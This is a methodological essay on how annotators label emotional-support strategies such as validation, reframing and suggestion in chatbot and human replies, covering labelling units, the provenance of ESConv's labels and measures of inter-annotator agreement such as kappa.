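Annotators can tell reflection from validation by asking whether the reply describes the user's feeling or says that it is understandable. "You must have been hurt" is a reflection, and "Anyone would have been hurt" is a validation. Gueorguieva and colleagues decide partly by grammar. They label "You must be terrified" as paraphrasing but "That must feel really frustrating" as validation, although both are guesses about a feeling and neither calls it reasonable.

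Affirmation can also be hard to tell from paraphrase. A bare "You kept going" may only restate what the user said about the forty applications. It becomes an affirmation when the reply gives the user credit for this, for example by adding "and that took determination" or even just "anyway". Gueorguieva and colleagues split sentences that do both. In "It's really impressive that you kept working on this for so long", they label the first part empowerment, their name for affirmation, and the rest paraphrasing.

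Their instructions to the language model that did the labelling also tell it to prefer validation to empowerment when in doubt. This default makes labels more consistent, but it counts every sentence that could be either as validation. If the replies contained 20 clear cases of validation, 20 clear cases of empowerment and 10 sentences that could be either, the model would label 30 as validation and 20 as empowerment. Readers need to know about the default to interpret that difference.

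### Reframing, reassurance and contradiction

The user believes the brother wanted to humiliate them. A chatbot that doesn't share this view, or doesn't want to encourage it, could reply in at least three ways:

- "He may have hoped someone in the family could help you find work."
- "This will blow over."
- "He didn't do it to humiliate you."

The first reply is a reframing because it offers another explanation of what the brother did. The second is reassurance and leaves the user's explanation unchanged. The third is a contradiction because it denies the user's explanation without offering another.

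Annotators can first check whether the reply offers another explanation or meaning for what happened. If it does, it is a reframing, even if it also disagrees with the user, as in "He didn't do it to humiliate you, he was worried about you." A reply that only denies the user's interpretation is a contradiction, and one that only promises that things are or will be fine is reassurance. A confident tone doesn't change the label, so "He was worried about you" is still a reframing even when the chatbot has no evidence for it.

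Published schemes label similar sentences differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues have a category called reappraisal, which covers both new interpretations and general optimism about the future, such as "Everything will be okay". They took this from an earlier coding system in psychology. They label "You'll get through this" as empowerment because it expresses confidence in the person. *HEART* uses a nearly identical sentence, "I'm confident that you'll find a way through this challenge", as an example of offering hope.

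It is better to label all predictions that things will turn out well as reassurance, whether the subject of the sentence is "it" or "you". There is some reason to count optimism as reappraisal, since someone who believes that a problem will pass does see it differently. But a chatbot could then score highly for reappraisal by ending every reply with "Things will look up", which doesn't ask the user to reconsider anything about the brother. That score would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot helps people consider other explanations.

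Labelling schemes often have no category for contradiction, or put it in the same category as reframing. Chu and colleagues, for example, use a single label for boundaries, pushback and referrals. When they had another language model sort the turns with this label into finer groups, the mix differed greatly between chatbots. For GPT-4.1, 54% of these turns referred the user to outside help and 17% pushed back on what the user had said. For Character.AI, 6% were referrals and 64% were pushback. Even the finer group for pushback doesn't separate replies that offer another explanation from replies that just disagree.

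Chu and colleagues give "It sounds like you are carrying the guilt for a mistake they made" as an example of reframing. It opens like a reflection, and a search for typical phrases would probably classify it as one. If the user has been blaming themselves, it is a reframing because it offers a different account of who was responsible. But if the user had already said that the mistake was somebody else's, it would agree with them and count as endorsement.

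Similarly, "Your brother handled that badly" endorses the view of the user in the example, but would be a reframing for someone who had written "I should have told them weeks ago, so it's my own fault they found out like that." Annotators therefore need to see what the user said to tell reframing from endorsement.

Reframing also overlaps with suggestion. Inaba's definition of a suggestion includes proposing a new perspective, and Gueorguieva and colleagues count "Try to think about it this way" as advice because it recommends a mental action. But *HEART* gives "Have you considered looking at the situation from this angle?" as an example of providing a different perspective. The simplest way to tell them apart is to check whether the reply itself supplies the new interpretation. "Perhaps he was worried about you" does, so it is reframing. "Try to see it from his side" is a suggestion because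 it leaves the user to come up with an interpretation.

### Suggestion, information and questions

Information can come very close to advice:

- "People often find a letter easier than a phone call."
- "You might find a letter easier than a phone call."

The first sentence is a general statement about people, though most readers would take the hint. The second presents writing a letter as something this user could do. Inaba distinguishes the two by whether the counsellor encourages the client to act. Gueorguieva and colleagues count a statement as advice only if it contains a clear or implied action, and they treat "Sunshine is good for your mental health" as information.

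Almost any useful fact could count as an implied suggestion, so annotators need a stricter test. They can label a sentence as a suggestion if it presents a specific action as something the user could do, and as information if it makes a general statement, even one that clearly hints at an action. This will miss some indirect advice, but annotators won't have to guess what a reply implies. When a reply gives both an action and a reason for it, Gueorguieva and colleagues label them separately. In "You could write to him, because a letter gives you time to choose your words", the first half is advice and the second is information.

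Referrals are hard to classify as either advice or information. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' scheme, "If I were you I would see a therapist" is advice, while a helpline number is information. Chu and colleagues told their labelling model to put any recommendation of a crisis line or outside professional in the boundaries, pushback and referrals category, whatever else was in the reply. To study whether chatbots refer people to help when they should, researchers would need to record referrals separately.

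A question can also carry a suggestion:

- "Have you told him?"
- "Have you thought of telling him?"

The first is a question about whether something has happened. The second is also phrased as a question, but it introduces telling the brother as an option, and a user could act on it without answering. Chu and colleagues count suggestions phrased as questions as functional support, their category for advice and information. Several of *HEART*'s examples of advice are also questions, such as "Have you tried deep breathing or mindfulness exercises to manage stress?" Gueorguieva and colleagues split such sentences, labelling "Have you tried" as questioning and "talking to someone" as advice.

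Inaba's instructions classify "How about trying...?" as a suggestion and "Have you tried anything?" as an open question, because the second invites the client to explain. They include rules for telling suggestions from information and open questions from closed ones, but none for telling suggestions from questions, so an annotator could reasonably label "Have you thought of telling him?" as either.

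The rule for questions can be the same as for information. A question that presents a specific action as an option is a suggestion, and words such as "thought of", "considered" and "tried" usually show this. "Have you tried anything?" remains a question because it doesn't mention a specific action. "Have you told him?" is also a question, unless the chatbot goes on to recommend telling him.

How annotators label suggestions worded as questions can greatly change how a chatbot appears to behave. Suppose its replies contain ten ordinary questions and ten suggestions, six of which are worded as questions. Annotators who label those six as suggestions will count ten of each. Annotators who label everything with a question mark as a question will count sixteen questions and four suggestions, and the chatbot will seem to spend most of its time finding out about the user.

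### One reply under four schemes

The effect of these differences is easiest to see in a single reply. Suppose the chatbot's reply has six sentences, in this order: a reflection, a validation, an affirmation, a reassurance, an endorsement and a suggestion. The table gives the label each sentence would most likely get under four schemes, based on each scheme's definitions and examples.

| Sentence | Inaba | Gueorguieva and colleagues | *HEART* | Chu and colleagues |
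|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It sounds as if you felt shown up in front of everyone." | Reflection | Paraphrasing | Reflective statements | **Emotional validation** |
| "Anyone would be hurt by that." | Reflection | **Validation** | **Emotional validation** | **Emotional validation** |
| "You've shown real determination since." | Affirmation | Empowerment | Affirmation | **Emotional validation** |
| "It will get better." | Unclear | Reappraisal | Offer hope | **Emotional validation** |
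| "He was wrong to do that." | Inform, as an opinion | Emotional expression | None fits | **Emotional validation** |
| "Have you thought of telling him?" | Suggest or closed question | Questioning and advice | Suggest options | Functional support |
| **Sentences labelled as validation** | **0 of 6 (0%)** | **1 of 6 (17%)** | **1 of 6 (17%)** | **5 of 6 (83%)** |

The share of validation in the same text ranges from 0% to 83%, depending on the labelling scheme. A reader who compared Inaba's figures with those of Chu and colleagues without reading the definitions could conclude that one chatbot was cold and the other did little but comfort people. ESConv would also give 0%, because it has no category for validation.

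The last column depends on how much of Chu and colleagues' documentation an annotator has read. Their short definition of emotional validation, "affirms feelings only", would fit just the first two sentences. But their comparison with older schemes also puts affirmation, reassurance and empowerment under emotional validation, and their instructions to the labelling model add agreement with a user's complaint. An annotator using the same scheme could therefore arrive at 33% or 83%.

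*HEART* has a different problem, overlapping categories, which the table hides by giving only one label per sentence. Fourteen of its fifteen categories have the same names as categories in ExTES, and some of the overlaps are the same too. Its example of emotional validation is "It's completely normal to feel sad in a situation like this." Its example of avoiding judgement and criticism is "It's understandable that you felt that way in that situation." Someone who saw the two sentences without their headings couldn't tell which category each belonged to. The example for normalising experiences also tells the user that "it's okay to feel this way".

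*HEART* allows a reply to have several labels, so annotators don't have to choose among the three categories. But a chatbot that wrote only "Anyone would be hurt by that" could then receive all three labels and seem to have used three strategies. Merging the categories before counting would prevent this.

Each sentence in the table also has its own label, whereas Chu and colleagues give one label to a whole chatbot turn. Their definition of functional support includes advice that follows validation, so this reply, which ends with a suggestion, would probably count as functional support. The share of validation would then drop from 83% to zero.

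## Dividing a reply and assigning labels

The share of validation in the six-sentence reply fell from 83% to zero when a single label had to cover the whole reply, even though the definitions stayed the same. Besides defining the strategies, an annotation team must therefore decide before it starts how much text each label covers, how many labels that text can have, how much of the conversation annotators read, and whether they also grade how strongly a strategy appears.

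Suppose a user writes: "My flatmate has hardly said a word to me since I asked for her half of the gas bill. I think she wants me out. I can't relax in my own home." The chatbot answers in 100 words:

"It makes sense that you can't relax at home when your flatmate has barely spoken to you since you asked for her half of the gas bill. She may be embarrassed about being short of money rather than trying to push you out. You could send her a short message tonight saying you'd like to sort this out together. You could also offer to let her pay in two or three instalments over the next few months. It might also help to spend one or two evenings with a close friend this week."

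The opening words validate the user's unease, and the rest of that sentence, from "when" onwards, paraphrases what the user said. The sentence about embarrassment is a reframing. The last three sentences are suggestions.

### Turn, sentence or phrase

Whole turns are the quickest unit to label, because annotators don't have to decide where one strategy stops and the next begins. They also suit research on how conversations develop, since users respond to the whole turn. But a label on a turn doesn't show how much of the reply a strategy takes up or where it appears.

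Labelling by sentence keeps some of that detail. Software can split a reply at the full stops, so all the annotators start with the same units. *WHoW* (2024), a study of how moderators run debates and panel discussions, labels the moderators' turns this way. But one sentence can serve two purposes. If annotators can give each sentence only one label, they must record the chatbot's opening sentence as either a validation or a paraphrase, even though it is both.

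Annotators who label phrases, as Gueorguieva and colleagues did, can record both, but they have to agree on boundaries as well as labels. If the chatbot had written "You could text her or leave a note, maybe with a proposed date for the payment", one annotator might see a single suggestion and another might see three. A common solution is to count neighbouring passages with the same label as one. That works well for studying the order of strategies, but it counts the chatbot's three suggestions as one.

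Labelling individual phrases is the safest choice if a team has the resources, because the team can always work out a turn's strategies from its phrase labels, but not the reverse. A team that only wants to know whether a chatbot ever reframes doesn't need the extra work.

### One label or several

Allowing only one label per unit makes the results easy to report, since the percentages add up to 100. Inaba, for example, gives every counsellor utterance exactly one of 11 labels. But with units as long as the flatmate reply, annotators need a rule for which strategy to record. One annotator might choose suggestion because it takes up most of the reply, and another might choose validation because it comes first. They would count as disagreeing even if they had noticed the same strategies.

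A compromise is to record a main label and an optional second one, as the human annotators in the study by Chu and colleagues did. This is enough for a short message that comforts the user and then asks a question. But two labels leave out two of the four strategies in the flatmate reply, and the team has to decide whether to count it as agreement when one annotator's main label is the other's second label.

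The remaining option is to record every label that applies. Annotators effectively answer a yes-or-no question about each strategy, so they never have to rank a validation against a suggestion. But they have to keep the whole list in mind for every reply, and they can easily overlook a brief reframing in the middle of a paragraph. Teams interested in one strategy can avoid this by asking only about that one. In *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), a study of validation in English and Japanese dialogue, raters judged only whether each response was validating.

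A pilot is a good way to find out whether one label is enough. After its pilot, *WHoW* let annotators give a sentence several labels for the moderator's motive, cut the sentence-type categories from eight to six, and added a decision tree to help annotators choose.

The number of labels allowed per reply can affect what researchers conclude about chatbots. Several studies had found that language models rarely make suggestions to people seeking support. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, argue that this was partly because those studies asked the models for one strategy at a time. When they let models use one or more per reply, most of the models often asked questions and made suggestions. DeepSeek-R1, which human raters scored highest, did both more often than the human supporters in ESConv. This isn't a clean test, because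 Bai and colleagues compared raw counts and the models' replies were longer, which left more room for every strategy. Still, a model limited to one strategy per reply can't also make a suggestion when it chooses to comfort the user.

### The share of suggestion in one reply

The table applies these choices to the flatmate reply. The definitions and the text stay the same throughout.

| Unit and number of labels | Labels recorded | Share of suggestion |
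|---|---|---|
| Whole turn, one label (the strategy with the most words) | Suggestion | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Whole turn, one label (the strategy that comes first) | Validation | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Whole turn, every label that applies | Validation, paraphrase, reframing, suggestion | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Sentence, one label each (the strategy that comes first) | Validation, reframing, three suggestions | 3 of 5 (60%) |
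| Phrase | Validation, paraphrase, reframing, three suggestions | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Phrase, with neighbouring repeats merged | Validation, paraphrase, reframing, suggestion | 1 of 4 (25%) |

These figures are all valid, but they measure different things. The phrase labels come closest to measuring how much of the reply consists of suggestions. By word count, the share is 57%, because the three suggestions contain 57 of the 100 words.

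The 25% for whole turns is the easiest figure to misread. It means that suggestion is one of the four strategies in the reply, and it would still be 25% if the chatbot had made ten suggestions. Researchers who record every label that applies should normally report the share of replies that contain a suggestion, here 100%, rather than suggestion's share of all the labels.

Merging neighbouring repeats makes the result depend on the order of the sentences. If the chatbot had put the reframing between the first and second suggestions, the merged labels would be validation, paraphrase, suggestion, reframing and suggestion. The share of suggestion would rise from 25% to 40% without any change to the wording. Merging also makes people's support appear less varied. Bai and colleagues found 258 different sequences of strategies in the supporters' turns in ESConv, but only 193 after they merged neighbouring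 messages with the same label.

### Why long replies make the choice matter more

These choices make little difference to a short message with one strategy. "Have you thought of sending her a message?" is 100% suggestion under every method in the table. Many human messages in this research are about that simple. The supporters' messages in ESConv average about 20 words. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, used a larger version of the dataset with 1,300 conversations and found that 82.3% of its 15,325 supporter turns had a single strategy label.

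Chatbots write longer messages than people typically do. The six models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested averaged 120 to 234 words per reply, with 9 to 16 labelled passages. A whole-turn label therefore leaves out far more of a chatbot's reply than of a typical human message, which is a serious problem when comparing the two.

Suppose a friend of the user makes the same six points as the chatbot, but in separate messages, waiting for an answer before sending the next. Three of the friend's six turns are suggestions, so the share is 50% under every method. The chatbot's share is 100% if the longest strategy gets the only label, 25% if the turn gets every label that applies, and 50% if annotators label phrases. A researcher could therefore report that the chatbot suggests twice as often as the friend, or half as often, although both gave the same advice. The two shares match only if annotators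 label phrases without merging them, or if the researcher counts words.

Recording only whether a strategy is present also hides differences between long replies, because a longer reply is more likely to contain at least one instance of nearly every strategy. If every reply from two chatbots contains a validation and a suggestion, their results for those strategies will be identical, even if one chatbot gives a sentence of advice and the other a numbered list of nine steps.

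### How much of the conversation annotators see

Annotators need at least the user's latest message to identify a paraphrase, as they do to tell reframing from endorsement. In the flatmate reply, "your flatmate has barely spoken to you" is a paraphrase because the user had just said so. If the user had mentioned only the unpaid bill, the chatbot would have made up the silence. An annotator who sees only the reply can't be sure which happened.

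Annotators may need to see much more of a conversation than the last few turns. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a user mentions a recent trauma and, eight turns later, describes feeling constantly on edge. Their counselling model replies that the trauma seems to be causing this. An annotator who saw only the last few turns wouldn't know that the user had mentioned the trauma, and might think the chatbot had come up with this explanation by itself.

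Chu and colleagues supplied up to four earlier turns, and their results were stable when they allowed as many as 16. Their categories are fairly broad, however, and a scheme that separates reframing from endorsement probably depends more on what the user said earlier.

The main argument against showing annotators the whole earlier conversation is time, since some conversations run to hundreds of turns. A reasonable compromise is to show a fixed number of earlier turns and let annotators open the rest when they need it. They shouldn't see the user's next message. Reading "Thanks, that really helped" could persuade them that a vague sentence was a validation, and the labels would then be useless for testing whether validation helps.

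### Presence or strength

The labels so far record only whether each strategy is present or absent. Annotators can also grade each strategy, as in Epitome, where the ratings are strong, weak and absent. Grades separate a reply that says "that makes sense" in passing from one that explains at length why the user's unease is understandable.

A "strong" suggestion might be detailed, forceful ("You must talk to her tonight") or good, and annotators who aren't told which of these to grade will each choose for themselves. If the team wants to measure quantity, it can count the words in each labelled phrase instead of grading. For anything else, it is usually easier to decide first whether the strategy is present and rate its strength only if it is, so that a disagreement about strength doesn't look like one about presence.

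### How ESConv got its labels

All of this assumes that someone reads a finished reply and decides which strategy it uses. ESConv's labels were produced differently, which matters because many researchers rely on them. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of research on emotional support chatbots, reports that the ESConv paper had 330 citations on Google Scholar by June 2025. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which compares real and synthetic counselling conversations, still uses ESConv's eight strategies for all its datasets.

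Liu and colleagues used an eleven-part tutorial to train crowdworkers as supporters, with one part for each of their three stages of support and each of the eight strategies. Every part had a conversation excerpt and a quiz question. Only 425 of the 5,449 applicants (7.8%) passed.

In ESConv, the supporter picked a strategy from the list and then wrote a message to carry it out. Supporters who wanted to use several strategies were encouraged to send several messages. Each message therefore has one label, and a turn can contain more than one message. Bai and colleagues found that 2,525 of 13,767 supporter turns (18%) used more than one strategy, and one turn used seven.

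That 18% is probably too low, because supporters didn't always split their messages. One of them told a lonely user, "I understand that can be very isolating," then asked whether any family or friends lived nearby. The whole message has the label "question". Later in the same conversation, the supporter described being in pain after a car accident and asked how the user had got hurt. That message has the label "self-disclosure".

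The label records what the supporter intended, and nobody had to check whether a reader would recognise the same strategy. A supporter might choose reflection of feelings and then write mostly advice, but the label would still be reflection.

Liu and colleagues later asked newly qualified supporters to review 2,545 messages from earlier conversations, or 17.1% of the total. The research team checked each label that more than 75% of the reviewers disagreed with, and changed 139 of them.

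That is 5.5% of the reviewed messages, but that share is not the error rate, because the team looked at a label only if more than 75% of its reviewers disagreed with it. With four reviewers, for example, all four had to disagree. A label that half the reviewers thought wrong would have stayed. The 139 changes affected only 0.9% of all 14,855 labels, and more than four-fifths of the messages had no review. ESConv's labels therefore mostly record what writers intended, with a few corrections by readers.

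### Using ESConv's labels as the correct answers

Researchers often treat these labels as the correct answers when they test a labelling program. But the program has only the text to go on, so it may be marked wrong for a sensible label. In their overview of the strategies, Liu and colleagues give "I understand how anxious you are" as an example of reflection of feelings. In the conversation about the closed school, however, "I can see how that would make you frustrated" has the label restatement or paraphrasing. A program that learned from the first example and labelled the second as a reflection would be marked wrong, though most readers would probably agree with it.

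Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) had so much trouble telling suggestions from information that they merged the two categories in *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*. One message labelled as information asks whether the user could reframe how they look at their clients' money problems. By the rule given earlier, that is a suggestion, because it leaves the user to find the new interpretation.

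Cheng and colleagues also found that about half of the "others" category was pleasantries, which they moved to a new category for greetings. They treated the rest as unlabelled because they thought many of those messages belonged under one of the named strategies. The unlabelled messages made up 7.5% of the supporters' messages, far more than the 0.9% of labels that Liu and colleagues had corrected.

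It is not unusual for readers to interpret a text differently from its writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the emotions that writers reported with those that outside annotators, both people and language models, inferred from the text, and finds marked differences. Writers are the better authority on what they felt, but for a chatbot's reply the reader's view is more useful, because the user sees only the words.

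Asking a chatbot to name its own strategies recreates the problem in ESConv. Bai and colleagues had models name their strategies before writing each reply. When one user described an injury at work, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave very similar answers, each calling the experience traumatic, sympathising about the pain and asking how the user was coping. GPT-4o named one strategy, reflection of feelings, while DeepSeek-R1 named three. Counting the models' own labels would make DeepSeek-R1 look much more versatile, although a reader would find nearly the same strategies in both answers.

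ESConv's labels cause a different problem when researchers use them to test whether a chatbot picks the right strategy, because there is often more than one good way to answer someone and the dataset contains only what one supporter chose. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose exactly the same sequence of strategies as the supporter in fewer than 1% of turns, compared with 34% for their best model trained on ESConv. A model limited to one strategy could not match any of the 452 turns in which the supporter used several.

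A low match doesn't mean the support was poor. In the study by Bai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 matched the supporters' strategies in only 4% of turns, yet six raters with backgrounds in psychology gave its replies an average of 5.6 out of 7 overall, compared with 4.4 for the supporters' own. The raters said they tended to favour longer replies, so the scores don't prove that DeepSeek-R1 chose better strategies. Still, the supporters' choices are hard to defend as the only right ones. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score how well the strategies in ESConv's human replies suited the conversation, the average was 2.66 out of 5.

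ESConv remains a good source for studying what trained crowdworkers chose to do and when. Researchers testing a labelling program on it should first have several people label a sample of the messages without seeing the original labels. If the program's labels match theirs but differ from the dataset's, the program is probably not at fault.

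## Measuring agreement between annotators and finding why they disagree

The simplest way to compare two annotators is to count how often they give a reply the same label. If they match on 80 of 100 replies, their raw agreement is 80%. But annotators who never read the replies would also match some of the time, and could match nearly always when a strategy is rare. For example, two annotators who answer "no reframing" to every reply agree perfectly, but we learn nothing about the replies from their labels.

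Kappa subtracts the agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but used every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is below 0 when annotators match less often than that.

### Two cases with 80% raw agreement

Suppose two annotators read 100 chatbot replies and record whether each contains validation, then do the same for reframing.

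| | Validation | Reframing |
|---|---|---|
| Both say it is present | 40 | 5 |
| Both say it is absent | 40 | 75 |
| Only the first annotator says it is present | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second annotator says it is present | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| **Kappa** | **0.60** | **0.22** |

Each annotator found a validation in 50 of the 100 replies, and they agreed on 80% of replies. If they had labelled at random at the same rate, both would have said "present" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of replies and "absent" for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. They also agreed on 80% of replies for reframing, but each found it in only 15 replies, so chance agreement is (0.15 × 0.15) + (0.85 × 0.85) = 0.745 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

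The lower kappa for reframing reflects a real problem. Of the 25 replies in which at least one annotator saw a reframing, both annotators saw it in only five. For validation, both saw it in 40 out of 60. A researcher who wants to study this chatbot's reframings can't be sure which replies to look at.

Kappa can be lower for reframing even if the annotators were just as careful and its definition is just as good, because kappa also depends on how common a strategy is. For example, two annotators might each correctly label 90% of the replies that contain a strategy and 90% of those that don't, making their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.64 if half the replies contained the strategy, but 0.25 if only 5% did, even though their raw agreement would be 82% in both cases.

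A positive label is less trustworthy when the strategy is rare. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 contain the rare strategy, and each annotator finds 45 of them. But each also wrongly labels 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the replies with the label don't contain the strategy. A rare strategy can therefore look unreliable even when annotators recognise it as well as a common one, and its labels are in fact less useful.

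Kappa is also less stable for rare strategies. If each annotator in the table had accepted one of the other's disputed reframing labels, reducing their disagreements from 20 to 18, kappa would have risen from 0.22 to 0.33. The same change for validation would have raised it only from 0.60 to 0.64. A single cut-off, such as the 0.6 or so above which researchers often call kappa "substantial", makes little sense for strategies that differ so much in frequency. Publishing the counts for each label along with its kappa is more informative.

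A team can also test its annotators on a sample with extra examples of a rare strategy, as Chi and colleagues did for endorsement. The resulting kappa measures agreement on that sample and would probably be lower on a chatbot's ordinary replies.

### Measures for grades, groups and several labels

Plain kappa suits two annotators who choose between labels with no natural order. Weighted kappa is for ordered grades and counts small disagreements less than large ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

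Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Wu used it for the ten practitioners who labelled AnnoMI. The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings and estimates how much of their variation comes from differences between the replies rather than differences between the raters or random error. It is usually close to weighted kappa with quadratic weights, so rough comparisons between the two are reasonable.

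When annotators can give a reply several labels, researchers sometimes report Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator chooses validation and suggestion and the other chooses validation and reframing, the similarity is one-third. Unlike kappa, Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

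### Published agreement on strategy labels

In the oldest study in the table below, *A Dialogue Annotation Scheme for Weight Management Chat*, Manuvinakurike, Bharadwaj and Georgila (2018) collected 26 role-played chats about weight loss in which one crowdworker advised another. They labelled "processes of change", such as relying on other people's support or replacing an unhealthy habit with a healthier one.

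In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) studied cheerful language that may come across as dismissive in replies to Reddit posts. Their annotators also labelled the kind of positive reframing in each reply, such as telling the user that the trouble will pass.

| Study | Annotators | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuvinakurike and colleagues | Two experts | Processes of change in 22 turns of weight-loss chat | Kappa 0.66 |
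| Wu | Ten motivational interviewing practitioners | Whether counsellors' utterances contained a question or a reflection, in seven transcripts | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 for questions, 0.66 for reflections |
| Inaba | Two crowd workers | 318 counsellor utterances, with one of 11 labels each | Kappa 0.67 |
| Chu and colleagues | Two of the researchers | 300 user turns and 300 chatbot turns | Kappa 0.66 for main labels, 0.81 counting second labels |
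| Chi and colleagues | Two annotators with clinical training, and about three lay raters per reply | Strength of soothing, reframing and endorsement in chatbot replies | Trained: weighted kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Lay: intraclass correlation 0.29, 0.27 and 0.08 |
| Almajed and ALdayel | Two trained annotators per conversation | Kinds of positive reframing in replies to Reddit posts | Kappa 0.82 for milder concerns, 0.31 for severe ones |

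Four rows show a kappa of 0.66 or 0.67, but this is a coincidence, and researchers can't use these figures to judge which scheme is the most reliable. Manuvinakurike and colleagues' figure comes from only 22 turns, so a few different decisions would have changed it noticeably. Wu's practitioners answered a yes-or-no question about reflection, while Inaba's crowd workers chose between 11 labels, including easily recognised ones such as greetings and thanks. Chu and colleagues' figure combines labels for users' messages with labels for chatbots' replies.

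The 0.40 for endorsement is more worrying than it looks because the sample contained extra examples of endorsement, so rarity is unlikely to be the main explanation. But the estimate is based on only 60 replies, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

The table omits ESConv because Liu and colleagues don't report how well annotators agreed on its strategy labels. Their appendix gives an average kappa of 0.576, but this measures how well three trained annotators agreed with an automatic filter on whether each of 100 conversations was good enough to count as effective support. The filter used survey answers and message length, and the researchers adjusted its thresholds with the help of these comparisons. They passed over a stricter version with a slightly higher kappa of 0.590 because it would have rejected many more conversations.

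The 0.576 therefore measures how well a filter matched three people on the quality of whole conversations. It doesn't show whether the three agreed with one another or whether a message was a reflection or a suggestion. The supporters chose the strategies for their own messages, so there was no second full set of labels to compare with theirs.

### When two labels both fit

Many disagreements arise because both annotators' labels are defensible. Sometimes the definitions overlap, so the same words fit both labels. Chu and colleagues' kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when they also counted second labels, and they attributed the difference to overlap between neighbouring categories such as validation and caring.

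In other cases, the text describes two processes at once. Manuvinakurike and colleagues give the example of someone whose mother is helping them snack on broccoli instead of chips. The mother's help is support from another person, and eating broccoli replaces an unhealthy habit. Sharper definitions won't settle which label is right, because both processes are present.

A team can find out why its annotators disagree by asking them to highlight the words behind each label. If two annotators highlight the same words but choose different strategies, the definitions of those strategies need a clearer boundary. If they highlight different words, they probably need to label shorter pieces of text or be allowed to use more than one label.

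Listing which labels the annotators confuse also helps. If 15 out of 20 disagreements are between validation and affirmation, one new rule could resolve most of them. If the disagreements involve every pair of labels, the annotators may be tired or may not have learned the scheme.

Recent studies of emotion labels give some idea of how often an utterance with a single label has a second reading. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, took 200 utterances from each of four well-known datasets. Two contain dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, one contains everyday conversations and one contains scenes performed by actors. Four people chose one emotion for each utterance, and the researchers counted the dataset's original label as a fifth opinion. Only 35% of utterances had strong agreement, defined as four matching labels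 out of five, and most of those were neutral. Average kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, depending on the dataset.

These results don't prove that all the competing labels were defensible, since some were probably slips. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) provides more direct evidence because its annotators could record up to three emotions per sentence. Three research assistants labelled the 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The two who labelled most of the book chose the same main emotion 42% of the time, but shared at least one emotion 62% of the time. So for about one sentence in five, a single-label scheme would have recorded a disagreement even though both annotators had noticed the same emotion.

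Even the 62% probably understates agreement a little. One annotator chose anticipation and fear where another left the main column empty and wrote "pessimism" in the space for other emotions. Those answers are close in meaning but count as a complete mismatch.

Support strategies may allow fewer defensible second labels than emotions do, because a codebook can include rules for difficult cases. But a chatbot's reply is usually much longer than a line of sitcom dialogue, so it has more room for several strategies. The emotion studies are good evidence that the problem is common, but their percentages don't apply to support replies.

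### Intention, context and distress

Suppose a chatbot tells someone who has just lost their father, "You'll feel better before you know it." One annotator labels this as reassurance because it is evidently meant to comfort the user. Another does not, because they think a grieving person would find it dismissive. Both understand the sentence in the same way, but one is labelling what it seems meant to do and the other its likely effect.

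The sentence predicts that things will improve, so it counts as reassurance under the earlier rule, even if the listener would take it badly. Human speakers' intentions also often make labelling difficult. Ben Khalifa and colleagues looked at utterances from one of the *Friends* datasets on which only two or three of the five labels matched. They judged the speaker's intention to be unclear in most of these, and utterances with several intentions outnumbered those with one.

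Unclear context was also common among these utterances. Results from the two *Friends* datasets also hint that context matters. Kappa was 0.43 for the dataset whose annotators had more than the written text to go on, and 0.14 for the other. But the second dataset also uses harder categories, including "powerful" and "peaceful", so the extra material may explain only part of the difference.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. Utterances on which all five labels differed showed the reverse pattern, with clearer intentions and context. If ambiguity were the only cause, these utterances should have been the most ambiguous.

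Severe distress seems to make annotation harder too, but the kappas in the table may overstate the effect. In Almajed and ALdayel's study, kappa for kinds of reframing was 0.82 for milder concerns and 0.31 for severe ones, but the overlap between annotators' labels, measured by Jaccard similarity, was nearly the same (0.75 and 0.72). A few labels were probably much more common than the rest for severe concerns, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa, as in the second worked case.

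The annotators also judged whether the positivity in a reply was dismissive, minimising or unrealistic. For these labels, kappa fell from 0.88 to 0.31 and Jaccard similarity from 0.90 to 0.49, so agreement did get worse. This makes sense because, to decide whether a cheerful remark belittles someone's grief, annotators must judge its effect on a person they have never met.

The topic of a post may also contribute to disagreement. Almajed and ALdayel sorted posts by forum, counting stress and grief forums as severe and advice forums as milder, without rating each post's severity. Replies about bereavement might be harder to label than replies about dating even if both users were equally upset.

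### Experts and laypeople

Experts are expensive, so researchers want to know when laypeople can replace them. Wu asked both groups to judge whether reflections were coherent and consistent with the conversation. People wrote some of the reflections and language models wrote the others, GPT-2 in one round and GPT-3 in another. The laypeople agreed well with one another, and their judgements correlated with the experts'. Wu concludes that laypeople are a viable alternative to experts for this task.

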